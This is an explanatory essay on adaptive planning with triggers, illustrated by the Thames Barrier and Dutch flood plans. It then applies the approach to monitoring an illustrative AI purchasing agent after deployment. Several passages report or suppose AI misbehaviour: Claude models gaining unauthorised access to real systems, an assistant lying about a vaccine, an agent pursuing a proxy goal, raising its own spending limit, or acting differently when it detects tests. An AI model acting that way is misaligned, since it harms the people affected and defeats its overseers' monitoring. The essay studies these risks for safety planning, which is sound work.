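An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of measures, each starting before the previous one stops being good enough. Robust decision making and adversarial training are both ways to look for failures before anyone builds the levee or releases the agent. An adaptive plan also allows for failures that become apparent only later. The town choosing between levees could build a low one on foundations wide enough for a high one, watch the river, and raise the levee if floods grow. Because raising it takes years, the planners have to decide in advance what to watch and how much change should prompt them to start.

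### From tipping points to a map of routes

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two older methods into a procedure for deciding when to change course. Planners first turn their objectives into measurable targets, such as keeping the annual chance of flooding below 0.1%. They then find each measure's adaptation tipping point, the level of change at which it no longer meets its target. For a storm barrier, this might be 50 cm of sea-level rise.

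The tipping point doesn't depend on how fast the sea rises, so engineers who disagree about the climate can still agree on it. They need climate scenarios only to estimate when the sea will reach it. If the tipping point is a 50 cm rise, the sea will reach it in 100 years at 5 mm a year, or in 50 years at 10 mm a year. Haasnoot and colleagues consider a rough estimate enough, such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

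Next, planners map which measures can follow which. In one example from the paper, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and four actions could replace it.

| Action chosen in year 4 | How long it meets the targets | What can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| A | To year 100 in every scenario | Nothing needed |
| B | About five years | A, C or D |
| C | To year 100, except in scenario X | A, B or D |
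| D | To year 100 in every scenario | Nothing needed |

The result resembles a metro map in which each line is an action, the end of a line is a tipping point, and transfer stations are where planners can switch to another action. A scorecard compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes. Action B looks poor unless it is cheap, because planners would soon need another action, and choosing action C means betting that scenario X won't happen.

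The cost of switching to another action later can matter as much as the cost of the first action. Suppose action A costs 100, action C costs 40, and moving from C to A later costs another 90. Ignoring the benefit of paying later, starting with C is cheaper on average if scenario X, which would require the move, has a probability below 67%. If new houses on the land that A needs raise the cost of the move to 200, starting with C is cheaper only if that probability is below 30%. Planners therefore choose their first actions together with steps that keep later ones available, such as reserving land.

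The last step is to decide what to monitor. This step comes from dynamic adaptive planning, which Haasnoot and colleagues call Adaptive Policymaking. Planners write a basic plan, ask what could make it fail, and take some precautions immediately. They also choose signposts, which are quantities to monitor, and triggers, which are the signpost values at which a prepared change begins.

The prepared change can be small or large. If a barrier's gates wore out faster than expected, its operators might add maintenance without changing the plan, or bring forward a planned upgrade. If the sea rose faster than in any scenario the planners had considered, they would need to reassess the whole plan. These contingency arrangements come from dynamic adaptive planning, and the tipping points and the map from the older pathways method.

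### Working out a trigger

The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because a new measure has a lead time, the time from the decision to change a plan until the change takes effect. If the signpost changes at a steady rate,

trigger = tipping point − rate of change × lead time

Suppose a city's barrier is adequate for up to 50 cm of sea-level rise, replacing it takes 15 years, and the sea rises 5 mm a year. The sea will rise 7.5 cm during the work, so work must start by the time it has risen 42.5 cm. If the rate doubles just as work starts, the sea will have risen 57.5 cm by the time the replacement is ready. It will pass 50 cm halfway through the work, and the city will have less protection than planned for the remaining seven and a half years.

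A delay in the work can do the same damage. If the sea keeps rising at 5 mm a year but the work takes 30 years, the sea again reaches 57.5 cm. Planners need to estimate correctly how long the work will take as well as how fast the sea will rise.

| Rate of sea-level rise | Trigger if the work takes 15 years | Trigger if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 42.5 cm | 35 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 35 cm | 20 cm |

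A cautious city could start at 35 cm, which would leave enough time if either the rate or the lead time doubled, but not if both did. If neither doubled, the city would have its new barrier 15 years before it needed one. At an interest rate of 3%, paying for the barrier 15 years later would make it about 36% cheaper in today's money. Starting early may still be worthwhile if a flood would cost far more than a barrier.

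Such works normally have long lead times. London's Thames Barrier came into use in 1982, 29 years after the flood that prompted it. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s and work began in 1974, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026), so construction took less than a third of those 29 years.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river in east London. The Environment Agency, the public body that operates it, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012 to manage tidal flooding to the end of the century and beyond. The estuary's defences, which also include 330 km of walls and embankments, protect 1.42 million people. Researchers cited by PreventionWeb estimated that the water level in the estuary would probably rise by 20–90 cm over a century, but they could not rule out 2 m.

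The Thames Barrier has two tipping points. The first comes when it is no longer high enough. It now protects central London against a storm tide with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year, and the Environment Agency expects it to stop meeting that standard in about 2070. The second comes when it has to close too often. Operators close it when the forecast water level would overtop the walls upstream, which happens more often as seas rise. The Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) sets a limit of 50 closures a year on average, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable.

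These two problems need different remedies. Higher walls upstream would let the operators admit higher tides and close the gates less often, but they wouldn't help the barrier to hold back a larger storm tide. For that, the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options. Four have very similar balances of costs and benefits:

- upgrading the existing barrier
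- upgrading it later and creating areas to store flood water
- building a new barrier downstream at Long Reach
- building one further downstream at Gravesend Reach

The other three options are barriers with two sets of gates, plus locks that would let ships through while the gates were closed. They cost more, and current projections of sea-level rise don't justify them. But the Agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks first, because it can't keep raising the walls upstream. It plans to raise some of them by about 50 cm by 2050 and up to another 50 cm by 2090. Raising them a third time would change the riverside too much, so a barrier would have to keep out many ordinary high tides as well. The tipping point for the walls therefore depends partly on a judgement about what Londoners will accept along the river.

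The plan fixes how high the walls will be after each round of raising, but the dates can change. If the sea rises faster than expected, defence owners build the same walls sooner. Engineers can therefore design a wall without knowing exactly when the city will need it.

The Agency reviews ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The indicators include sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the barrier's operations, and the number of people and properties at risk. Changes in some indicators lead to quick responses. For example, by the 2021 review the share of defences in their target condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5%, just below the target of 98%, so the Agency gave priority to repairing the rest.

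### Which dates moved, and why

In 2023, the Agency published its first full update of the plan. Three of the main deadlines moved.

| Deadline | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of defences upstream | 2065 | **2050** |
| Choosing how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | **2040** |
| Having the chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
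| Second raising of defences downstream | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of defences upstream | 2100 | **2090** |

The first upstream date moved mainly because of new estimates of how often the barrier will have to close. The Agency had adopted a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting point for ordinary high tides. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a model that simulates many possible sequences of tides, storm surges and forecasting errors. It includes a natural tidal cycle that makes closures more frequent in some years. At the peak of this cycle, closures could become a problem earlier than they would from the long-term trend alone.

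The date for choosing an option moved for a different reason. The new barrier must still be in operation by 2070, but the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that planning and approval need more time before construction, so the period between the decision and the deadline grew from 20 years to 30. The Agency also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. Both changes lengthen the lead time in the formula above, which brings the decision forward even if sea level rises exactly as planners expected.

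The earlier milestones owe more to new projections, better modelling and slower planning than to unexpected tide-gauge readings, although an Environment Agency press release attributed them to accelerating sea-level rise. The rise has accelerated at Southend-on-Sea, near the mouth of the estuary, where it averaged about 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018 but 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. But the original plan had already assumed a rate close to the recent one. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), a document on the revised plan, gives this as the reason for keeping the 2070 date.

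Gauge readings that match the projections so far are also weak evidence about the rest of the century, because they don't show whether the rise will accelerate as much as the Agency's highest projection requires. That projection is a rise of 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100. About 10 cm of that had happened by 2018, so the sea would have to rise by nearly 13 mm a year on average from then on, about three and a half times the recent rate.

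### Is the Thames plan already late?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials expected London to need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070. The gates were wearing out because they were closing more often than anticipated. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that the officials put the cost at £20 billion or more, at least twice earlier public estimates, and thought construction could take up to 30 years.

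If the work does take 30 years, it would have to start between 2020 and 2030 to deliver a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060. The plan's decision date of 2040 would be at least ten years too late. If the work took 20 years, 2040 would be just in time for a barrier needed in 2060. The Agency has not publicly confirmed the earlier dates. Its director for flood risk, Caroline Douglass, said the Agency was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

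The officials also expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. The Environment Agency can avoid some of those closures. It currently also closes the barrier to keep the tide out when the Thames is in flood, and *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* commits it to stop doing so for smaller river floods from 2035. This could prevent many closures in wet years. Of the 43 closures between mid-2013 and 18 February 2014, Carbon Brief counts 38 for river flooding and five for tides.

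The episode supports both the plan's admirers and its critics. Monitoring apparently revealed the problem at least 24 years before London would need the new barrier, and the plan already listed alternatives. But 24 years is less than the longest estimate of the lead time.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has an even stronger reason to start early. After the 1953 flood, the Dutch took about half a century to complete their programme of stronger dikes, dams and storm surge barriers, according to Climate Change Post. The present Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and freshwater supply, uses adaptive planning to decide what to do next.

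Dutch researchers developed the idea of an adaptation tipping point partly because plans based on climate scenarios kept going out of date. When the country's meteorologists published new scenarios in 2006, officials had to revise strategies based on the old ones. New scenarios change when a dike is likely to reach its tipping point, but not the tipping point itself.

The Delta Programme's chair said in 2010 that its aims were to keep options open and avoid lock-in. The programme has used a decision tree to show how one choice about shipping restricts later choices. Analysts have also studied freshwater supply in the southwestern Netherlands with real options analysis, which puts a value on being able to decide later, so planners can assess whether an option is worth the cost of keeping it open.

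The method also applies to droughts. One teaching example uses an invented river with flows based on Dutch records. Its planners want no more than about 7 days a year when the water is too low for ships, but the average over the previous 25 years was 29 days. The existing policy has already passed its tipping point, so there is no time to wait for a trigger.

### Signals that arrive too late

The most obvious signpost, the extreme event a system is designed to withstand, is often a bad one because it is so rare. The Thames Barrier is meant to withstand a storm tide with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. If that chance doubled, the probability of at least one such tide in 20 years would rise only from about 2% to 4%, so planners who waited for one would almost certainly not learn of the change in time.

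Closures have become more frequent, but the number varies widely from year to year. Carbon Brief counted four in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and over 100 from 2000 to early 2014. Because of the yearly variation, the Agency found no statistically significant increase in the annual number up to 2020. It also found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or natural variability. Hydrologists disagree about stationarity because of the same difficulty.

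Developers of the pathways method reply that a signpost need not be the thing planners care about. It should be timely, leaving enough lead time, and reliable, rarely missing a change or raising a false alarm. Average sea level meets both requirements better than extreme tides do, because it changes more steadily. Greenhouse gas emissions and the loss of Antarctic ice come earlier in the chain of causes, so they might give more warning, but they are less reliable because their effect on water levels in London is less certain.

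The Thames plan goes further by basing its deadlines on projections. The Agency could bring the upstream date forward by 15 years without waiting for any gauge to reach a set level. However, errors in the projections carry over into the deadlines, which is the problem planners hoped to avoid by using tipping points. Still, scientists can revise a projection quickly when they learn something new, whereas a slow system may not reach a measured trigger until after the best time to act.

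Planners can also shorten the lead time by preparing before the trigger. Suppose seven of the 15 years in the earlier example go on design, permits and buying land. If the city does all of that in advance, it can start the remaining eight years of construction at 46 cm instead of 42.5 cm. If the rate of sea-level rise then doubles, the sea reaches 54 cm by the time the barrier is ready, instead of 57.5 cm. The city also starts its most expensive work later, but if it never needs the barrier, it loses the money it spent preparing.

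### Choices that close other choices

Keeping options open is expensive. Until the Agency chooses a site for a possible new barrier, it needs rights to the land for every option, including the flood storage areas. Its areas of interest cover 4 km² at Long Reach and 7 km² at Gravesend Reach, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. It aims to secure the land by 2050 and wants suitable temporary uses for it in the meantime. If developers build on a site first, that option might become too expensive to use.

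Protection can also rule out later options. Between 2009 and the 2021 review, the population of the area covered by the plan rose by 14% and the number of homes by 17%. Good defences presumably encourage some of this growth, and every new home makes it harder to abandon a stretch of wall later. The map makes this dependence easier to see, provided that planners include how people respond to being protected, but an adaptive plan doesn't remove it.

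There is a good argument for closing some options deliberately. Four of the Thames options have similar balances of costs and benefits, and the original plan favoured only two: upgrading the existing barrier and building one at Long Reach. The update kept all of them open until 2040. If more study is unlikely to show which is best, choosing earlier would free land and let detailed design begin. But the flood storage option needs more reliable forecasts than the Agency has now, so waiting could provide useful information about it.

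### Acting on a trigger

A trigger has no effect if officials ignore it or redefine it when it becomes inconvenient. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether this has happened, as the Thames Barrier's closure limit shows. Operators closed the barrier exactly 50 times in the year to mid-2014, apparently reaching the limit. The Agency told Carbon Brief that the limit applied to an average over time, not to a single year. This is sensible, since most of those closures came from one exceptionally wet winter, and the average over the ten years to mid-2014 was at most 14. But unless everyone knows how many years the average covers, officials can choose the period after seeing the numbers.

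The barrier's expected life has also changed. Its designers expected it to last until 2030, the Agency later extended this to 2070, and the officials in the 2026 report suggested 2050 to 2060. Each revision may have been an honest response to evidence, but a government could make the same revisions because it was short of money, and the public would struggle to tell which had happened.

Divided responsibility for the defences can be a problem even when everybody accepts the trigger. The Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. It can legally maintain defences in London and charge their owners, but outside the area covered by an 1879 act it cannot force owners to maintain them. Rosanes reports that some people in the Agency doubt it can get enough landowners involved to raise the upstream walls.

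Planners can reduce these risks by publishing each trigger with its averaging period, naming who must respond, and arranging the money beforehand. Regular reviews also help, because officials must then explain a missed deadline, though none of these measures can compel a future government to spend £20 billion. The Environment Agency has kept up its reviews fairly well. It scheduled the next monitoring review for 2025, and its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page has a summary dated August 2026.

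### How to judge a plan that runs for a century

Haasnoot and colleagues cite a warning from 1993 that no short-term result can prove a planning method works. Following one plan for decades can't prove it either, unless there is a competing plan to compare it with. London can try only one plan on its estuary. If the city stays dry until 2100, the adaptive plan may be the reason, but a fixed plan with higher walls might have worked as well for less money.

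For other evidence, they applied the method on paper to a real decision about water management in the Rhine delta, and concluded only that the approach was worth testing and using further. This demonstration can show that planners are able to complete the steps, but not that governments will follow the resulting plan.

In the 14 years the Thames plan has been in use, the Agency has reviewed it repeatedly and moved three major deadlines, all to earlier dates. This is some evidence against the fear that officials will always postpone. But moving a deadline is much easier than meeting it. The first round of wall raising isn't due until 2040, and nobody has yet had to switch from one route to another.

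Simulations can provide the missing comparison by running an adaptive plan and a fixed one through the same futures. When RAND did this for the Inland Empire, the adaptive plan failed far less often, but a simulated agency always follows its own rules, and a real one may not. A harder test would add noisy measurements, late decisions and construction overruns, and measure how much delay the adaptive plan can tolerate before the fixed one does better.

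## How could AI developers plan for conditions to drift after release?

Before releasing a system, AI developers could list the conditions it depends on, choose signposts that would reveal a change in those conditions, and prepare a response to each change. A few people have proposed using methods for deep uncertainty in AI governance. For example, the online series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* recommends simulating how technology and society interact, then looking for policies that are robust across the results. Such proposals mostly concern policy towards AI as a whole, but a developer could start with a plan for one system.

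### A plan for a purchasing agent

The following plan is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. A manufacturer uses an AI agent to collect quotes for parts, pick suppliers and place about 500 orders a week. The agent's developers want it to get suitable parts on time at the lowest total cost. In training, the manufacturer's staff had vetted nearly all the suppliers, so the lowest quote was almost always the best one. The agent may therefore have learned the proxy goal of choosing the lowest quote.

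*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a similar hypothetical failure. An assistant has learned to schedule meetings in restaurants. It keeps doing so when this is against the user's interest, and persuades the user to come by lying about how well a vaccine works, and the user falls ill. The purchasing agent could likewise stay good at comparing quotes and placing orders while buying parts that break.

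| Assumed condition | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have vetted nearly all suppliers | Share of quotes from unvetted suppliers | 6% | Retrain the agent with examples of bad suppliers | 6 weeks |
| The same | The same | 11% | Hand orders involving unvetted suppliers over to human buyers | 1 week |
| Quotes include all charges | Average gap between invoice and quote over four weeks | 2% | Restrict the agent to orders below $2,000 | 1 hour |
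| The agent cares about quality as well as price | Choices in 60 test orders a month | 2 bad choices | Restrict the agent, then retrain it | 1 hour, then 6 weeks |
| The agent can't raise its own spending limit | Attempts to do so | 1 success | Withdraw the agent | Minutes, then 8 weeks to hire buyers |

The first two triggers come from the same tipping point. Suppose tests before release show that losses become unacceptable once 12% of quotes come from unvetted suppliers, and that the share is rising by one percentage point a week. Retraining takes six weeks, so it has to start at 6%. Handing the orders over takes one week, so the company can wait until 11% to start, and may never need to if the retraining works.

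The quicker responses matter because drift can be abrupt. If the company connects the agent to an online marketplace, the share of unvetted suppliers might jump from 4% to 30% in a day. Retraining would then finish six weeks late, and even the handover would take a week. The company would have to restrict the agent in the meantime.

The company can withdraw the agent quickly but may take longer to replace it. If the agent places 500 orders a week and a human buyer can place 100, the company needs five buyers to do the agent's work. If it had kept only one, 400 orders a week would go unplaced until it hired more. It could train some of its other staff as reserve buyers, but that would cost money even if the agent never failed. London's planners face the same kind of cost when they reserve land for a barrier they may not build.

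### What monitoring can detect

The company can monitor the agent's inputs, its behaviour and the outcomes of its orders. Changed inputs, such as quotes from new suppliers, usually appear first, and the company can detect them without knowing whether any order was a mistake, but many are harmless. Changed behaviour, such as a sudden preference for one supplier, can reveal a problem even if the inputs look the same, for instance after the developer updates the underlying model. Outcomes matter most but appear last, since a faulty part may not break for weeks.

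Delay in monitoring adds to the lead time. If the figures on suppliers reached the company four weeks late, it would need ten weeks' warning to retrain the agent in time, so the trigger would fall from 6% to 2%.

Developers may also be unable to detect a proxy goal from good outcomes, since an agent that wants the lowest quote does perfectly well as long as the lowest quote is the best one. The goal may be hard to detect even if the lowest quote is occasionally a bad deal. Suppose this is true of one order in 1,000, and that 2% of orders go wrong for ordinary reasons. The company places 26,000 orders a year, so it expects about 520 ordinary failures, give or take about 23. An agent that always chose the lowest quote would add 26 more, which the company could easily mistake for slightly bad luck.

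The same records are much more informative if the company looks separately at orders where the lowest quote came from a badly rated supplier. The agent would have failed in all 26 of them. However, the company has to suspect the proxy before it knows which orders to look at, and collecting 26 of them may take a year. If conditions change and one order in ten becomes a distinguishing situation, the agent makes 50 more mistakes a week. With a four-week delay before faults appear, it would make 200 of these mistakes before the company saw the first.

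The company can also create distinguishing situations by sending the agent test quotes that are cheap but clearly bad. An agent that fell for 5% of such quotes would have about a 95% chance of falling for at least one in 60 tests. This assumes that the agent doesn't recognise the tests and behave differently in them.

Sometimes an assumed condition is false from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

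Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some transcripts that should have been included. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as serious.

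The purchasing plan should therefore include ways to test its assumptions directly. Staff could regularly try to place an order above the agent's spending limit to confirm that the system blocks it. They could also feed the monitor a known bad order to check that it still raises an alarm.

### Changes that input monitors miss

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a distribution shift into an observable part and an unobservable part. Developers have standard ways to adjust for the observable part. If urgent orders made up 10% of the training data but make up half of current orders, developers can give urgent orders five times their original weight when they estimate how often the agent will fail. This works only if the agent still fails as often as it did before on orders that look the same.

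Suppose orders fail 1% of the time with sound suppliers and 41% of the time with nearly bankrupt ones, whose quotes look the same. In training, 2.5% of orders went to nearly bankrupt suppliers, so 2% of all orders failed. A recession then raises that share to 20%, and the overall failure rate to 9%. A monitor that tracks only the quotes would detect no change, and the adjusted estimate would still be 2%.

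Lin and colleagues calculate a limit on the size of this error:

largest error = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Developers can calculate the last two terms from their data. σ measures how much the model's errors vary beyond what the observed variables explain, and ν depends on how much the observed inputs have shifted. The other three terms describe the hidden variables. C_Y measures how well those variables would explain the model's errors, C_D measures how much they add to the shift, and ρ measures how closely those two effects are correlated.

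In the example, σ is 0.14, and ν is 1 because the quotes haven't changed. C_Y is about 0.45, C_D is about 1.12 and ρ is 1. The product is 0.07, which is the seven-point gap between the estimated failure rate and the true one.

But a developer wouldn't know the last three numbers. If they guessed half the true values for C_Y and C_D, they would calculate a worst case of 3.75% instead of 9%. Lin and colleagues suggest judging which values are plausible by comparing the hidden variables with ones the developer can observe. Once the developer has some outcomes from the new conditions, they can also use those to estimate how strong the hidden variables are. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models trained to do well in this worst case did better after a shift than models trained with the standard adjustments.

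The method assumes that anything that can happen in use also had some chance of happening in training. It would cover a recession that makes bankruptcies more common, but not a kind of fraud that didn't exist when the developer collected the data.

A variable can be hidden because it is absent from the text, like a supplier's debts, or because the model's internal representation of the text omits it. In the second case, a person reading the quote could notice the variable, but a monitor that relies on that representation would not detect it.

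### Agents that ask for help

An agent that could tell when a situation was unfamiliar could stop and ask a person for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this idea in CoinRun with agents that had learned to go to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They tried several rules for deciding when an agent should ask a supervisor for help, and the agents consistently performed better when they asked.

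However, the rules based on the agent's internal state made it ask only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this happened because the internal state did not represent the coin, so a coin in an unusual place didn't register as unfamiliar.

Benjamin Plaut, one of the researchers, continued this work with several collaborators. In CoinRun and a maze game, they found that the simple rule of asking for help after a while on an unsolved level worked better than sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations. The rule plausibly works because an agent that has run past the coin gets stuck at the far wall. The rule wouldn't help the purchasing agent much, because ordering a bad part takes no longer than ordering a good one.

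The supervisor in those experiments was another agent, trained in the test conditions. The manufacturer would use human buyers, whose time is expensive. Suppose that five of the 500 weekly orders need a person's attention. A detector that catches four of them but also flags 10% of the rest would refer about 54 orders a week, about 50 of them false alarms. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 13 hours. The buyers might also start approving referrals without much thought, since nearly all would be fine.

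If a review costs $10 and a bad order costs $2,000, a review that reliably catches mistakes is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. To apply this rule, the agent needs accurate probabilities. Plaut's group found that language models give fairly accurate probabilities for their answers to multiple-choice questions after initial training on text, but not after the further training that turns them into chatbots. The chatbots' probabilities were still higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A developer could therefore use past orders to find a good cut-off, but would need to recheck it as conditions changed.

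Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell designed an algorithm that asks for help to avoid irreversible mistakes. They proved that its performance approaches the supervisor's over time, while the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero. This is encouraging for a purchasing agent, which can't undo a bad order. But the result describes the long run, so the company may have to answer many questions in the first few months.

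If nobody is available, an agent can fall back on something safe, such as doing nothing. In one of the group's studies, language model agents tended to carry on with a task even when it was dangerous. The researchers then told the agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But for the manufacturer, doing nothing could also be costly, because a missing part might stop production.

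An agent that confidently pursues the lowest quote has no reason to ask whether it should. Plaut also acknowledges that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty, and presents asking for help as part of training, not a way to catch an agent that already has the wrong goal. The company would still need test orders and independent checks.

### Retraining on recent orders

Retraining an agent on its recent orders, like updating a flood model to present conditions, corrects for the change so far but doesn't predict further change. Frequent retraining may be enough if the drift is slow. But in the repeated retraining that Barzdukas and colleagues studied, the updates kept fixing the previous year's failures while the model kept failing the following year.

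Recent orders may also contain very little information about the agent's goal. If one order in 1,000 were a distinguishing situation, three months of purchasing would provide 6,500 orders but only six or seven distinguishing situations. Even those would be missing from the agent's records if, as a precaution, human buyers handled every order involving an unvetted supplier. The records would then contain only orders in which the lowest quote was a good choice, and retraining on them would strengthen the proxy goal. The developer should therefore include the orders that people handled, along with what they chose and how it turned out.

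The records are also incomplete because they show only what happened with the supplier the agent chose. If the agent stops using a supplier after two late deliveries, it will never find out whether that supplier has improved. The company could send a few unimportant orders to suppliers the agent would not have chosen, and accept any extra cost in exchange for the information.

Retraining can also introduce a new proxy. If it rewards the agent for orders that the human buyers approve, the agent might learn to choose whatever looks good to a busy buyer. As with the engineer who checked code, this goal and the intended one lead to different choices only when the person judging the work makes a mistake.

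A retrained agent should have to pass the same tests as a new one, including the old test orders. The developer could also give both versions the same 1,000 quotes and study the cases where they choose different suppliers. Two versions with a 98% success rate might still disagree in 30 cases, and those would be the best place to look for a change of goal. The company could then give the new version 5% of the orders at first, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

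### Changes that regulators approve in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows a form of this for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. If the purchasing agent came under similar rules, its developer might get approval in advance to retrain it every month on new suppliers. The developer would probably need a separate application to let the agent sign ten-year contracts, because FDA plans have to keep a device within its intended use.

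The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Providers must normally have a system reassessed after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment. The Act also calls for measures against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, as with the purchasing agent that never retries a supplier.

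These provisions mainly permit changes rather than require them. The Act's monitoring rules are closer to a signpost, because they require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If they have reason to think a system no longer complies with the Act, they must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

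In adaptive planning terms, that last duty sets the trigger at the tipping point, which leaves no lead time. That is enough if the provider can switch the system off safely, but if users depend on the system, a better plan would start the response earlier. The manufacturer couldn't rely on the Act for this, because buying parts probably isn't a high-risk use. The high-risk categories cover areas such as hiring, credit and education.

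A plan approved in advance also depends on its acceptance test. If the test measures only average accuracy, a developer could follow the plan exactly and still release a version with a different goal.

### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Several AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published safety frameworks that call for stronger safeguards to be in place when a model reaches certain thresholds of dangerous capability. These frameworks mostly track changes from one model to the next, while the purchasing plan mostly tracks changes in the world around a single model. A developer plausibly needs both, since a more capable agent can pursue a proxy in ways its predecessor couldn't find.

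Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before the company uses a new model internally and several kinds of monitoring afterwards. One limitation it lists is that models' capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger. A gradual trend in test scores would give little warning of such a change.

The signposts can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

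METR examined two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low. They credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

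Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If they are right about why the risk is low, Anthropic's plan assumes limited capability, and each new model may make that assumption less accurate.

The second part concerned the risk from AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should come before the danger. But a trigger can't reliably start a response if well-informed people disagree about whether the signpost has reached it. Anthropic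 had also changed this threshold since its previous risk report. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders have the same difficulty as with the Thames Barrier's closure limit.

In this case they can't check much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Such secrecy can have a legitimate purpose, but it can also mean that governments and customers learn about a trigger too late to prepare.

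Knowing what to measure is harder for AI developers than for planners on the Thames, who can agree on the height of the sea. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

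### Waiting before using a new model

A developer can also get more time to respond by slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up (Amodei, 2026). The formula for a trigger multiplies the rate of change by the lead time, so halving the rate gives as much extra room as halving the time needed to respond.

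In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving capabilities. The commitment doesn't rule out other internal uses during that time.

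*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much this would slow things down. The "full automation" column refers to AI that can do all AI research, and the "office work" column to AI that can do nearly all white-collar jobs.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of office work |
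|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They assume that the waiting period stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, and that the longer waiting period also applies to every small improvement in the models. By comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next large model by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during the delay.

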